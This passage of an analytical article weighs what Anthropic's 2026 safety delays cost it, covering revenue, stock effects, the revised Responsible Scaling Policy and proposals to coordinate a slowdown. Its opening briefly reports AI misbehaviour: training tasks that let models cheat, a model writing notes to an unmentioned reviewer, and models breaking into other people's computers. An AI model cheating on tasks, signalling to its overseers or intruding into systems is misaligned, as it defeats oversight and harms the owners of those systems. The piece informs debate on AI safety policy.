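During its month-long freeze, for example, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the reinforcement learning tasks it was using, ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that didn't work. Any developer would want to repair a broken task, because training on it wastes computing, and customers don't want a model that cheats on their work. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model had started writing notes in its code to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. A company that cared only about quality might also have discarded that training.

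The work of the 150 engineers raises a similar problem. If all of them spent two to three months on their new assignments, they did 300 to 450 months of work. But Anthropic moved them to security, reliability and privacy, and some of that work also has commercial value. Customers pay for reliable products, and security keeps competitors from stealing a model's weights.

Companies also had selfish reasons to pause after the July incidents. A company whose models have just broken into other people's computers has to think about lawsuits and lost customers, whatever it believes about AI risk. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it could be sued over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Commercial interest alone would probably have justified some pause, though perhaps a shorter one.

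A rule that Anthropic announced in November is harder to explain as self-interest. After training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. The rule slows Anthropic down, and most customers would never notice it. But it exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

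### Lost sales that nobody can see

A delay could be very expensive for Anthropic because its customers move quickly to new models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the last quarter before it filed its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

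But nobody can measure how much the delay cost Anthropic, because nobody can observe what it would have earned without the delay. A customer who wants a delayed model might go to a competitor, or might keep paying for an older Claude model until the new one arrives, in which case Anthropic loses little.

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third, when it paused some of its training. The precautions may have contributed to the slowdown, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions several other possible reasons, including unpopular models, strong competition from Astra and a seasonal drop in use. The quarterly figures don't show how much of the slowdown, if any, was due to safety work.

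The stock market doesn't provide a clear answer either. Anthropic had been public for 11 days when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the six-week delay on 30 November. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise seems to suggest that investors weren't worried about the cost, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day and that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Investors may therefore have accounted for much of the cost before the announcement.

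Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they also have to trust Anthropic about the length of the delay. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that no one else can check the dates.

In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. A lost lead is close to what early writers on the alignment tax worried about, and months are easier to estimate than lost sales. But this is a chief executive's estimate of his own company's sacrifice. In a later article, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

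### A promise to pause that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to accept a potentially much larger cost. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to its models' capabilities, committed it to pause training if those capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. The revised policy made pausing depend on whether Anthropic had a lead over its competitors. The company had always reserved the right to make such a change, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

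The new condition follows the reasoning in early writing on AI races, where a careful team can delay and stay ahead if the delay is shorter than its lead. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the most advanced systems might come from less careful companies. But the promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when companies are under the most pressure to skip precautions. Amodei himself says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

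Anthropic still chose to delay its next model later that year. The two decisions are compatible because a delay of about six weeks costs much less than a promise to stop for as long as necessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that follows her advice can't know in advance what the delay will cost. Anthropic has accepted a little of this uncertainty by saying it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

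### Sharing the delay

A company that loses mainly because its competitors keep going would lose less if they all slowed down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed doing this in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that others could trust its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

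A simple formula shows what coordination can and can't achieve. Suppose a company delays by d weeks and its competitors delay by r weeks. Let a be the value of the sales it postpones each week, and b the value of each week of its lead. Its loss is:

$$L = a\,d + b\,(d - r)$$

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 3, a company that delays six weeks by itself loses 6 + 18 = 24. If its competitors also delay six weeks, it loses only 6. Some of the cost remains because every company sells its new models later.

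Competition seems to affect how much delay Anthropic will accept. It has chosen to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. Competition may not be the only reason for the shorter wait, since Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and says it may get longer.

Companies can't simply agree on such limits among themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore proposed legislation including risk assessments, mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development.

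OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the September proposal and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also supported it. But he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies that did this would lose sales but could protect their lead in research. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own testing.

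Even the first step, giving evaluators employee-like access, could expose AI companies' trade secrets. thezvi writes that this is partly why the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything such access implies.

### Who objects to slowing down

President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

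Both reactions concern Chinese developers, which an agreement among American companies would leave out. In the formula, r is zero for a Chinese developer that keeps going, however well the American companies coordinate. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a shared delay of three months would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. He wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

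Other critics worry less about the delay than about who controls it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown might suit the leader better than the companies trying to catch up, because it could preserve the leader's advantage.

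Not every competitor was emphasising caution by the end of November. Constantin points out that the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay and asked for legal limits on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.
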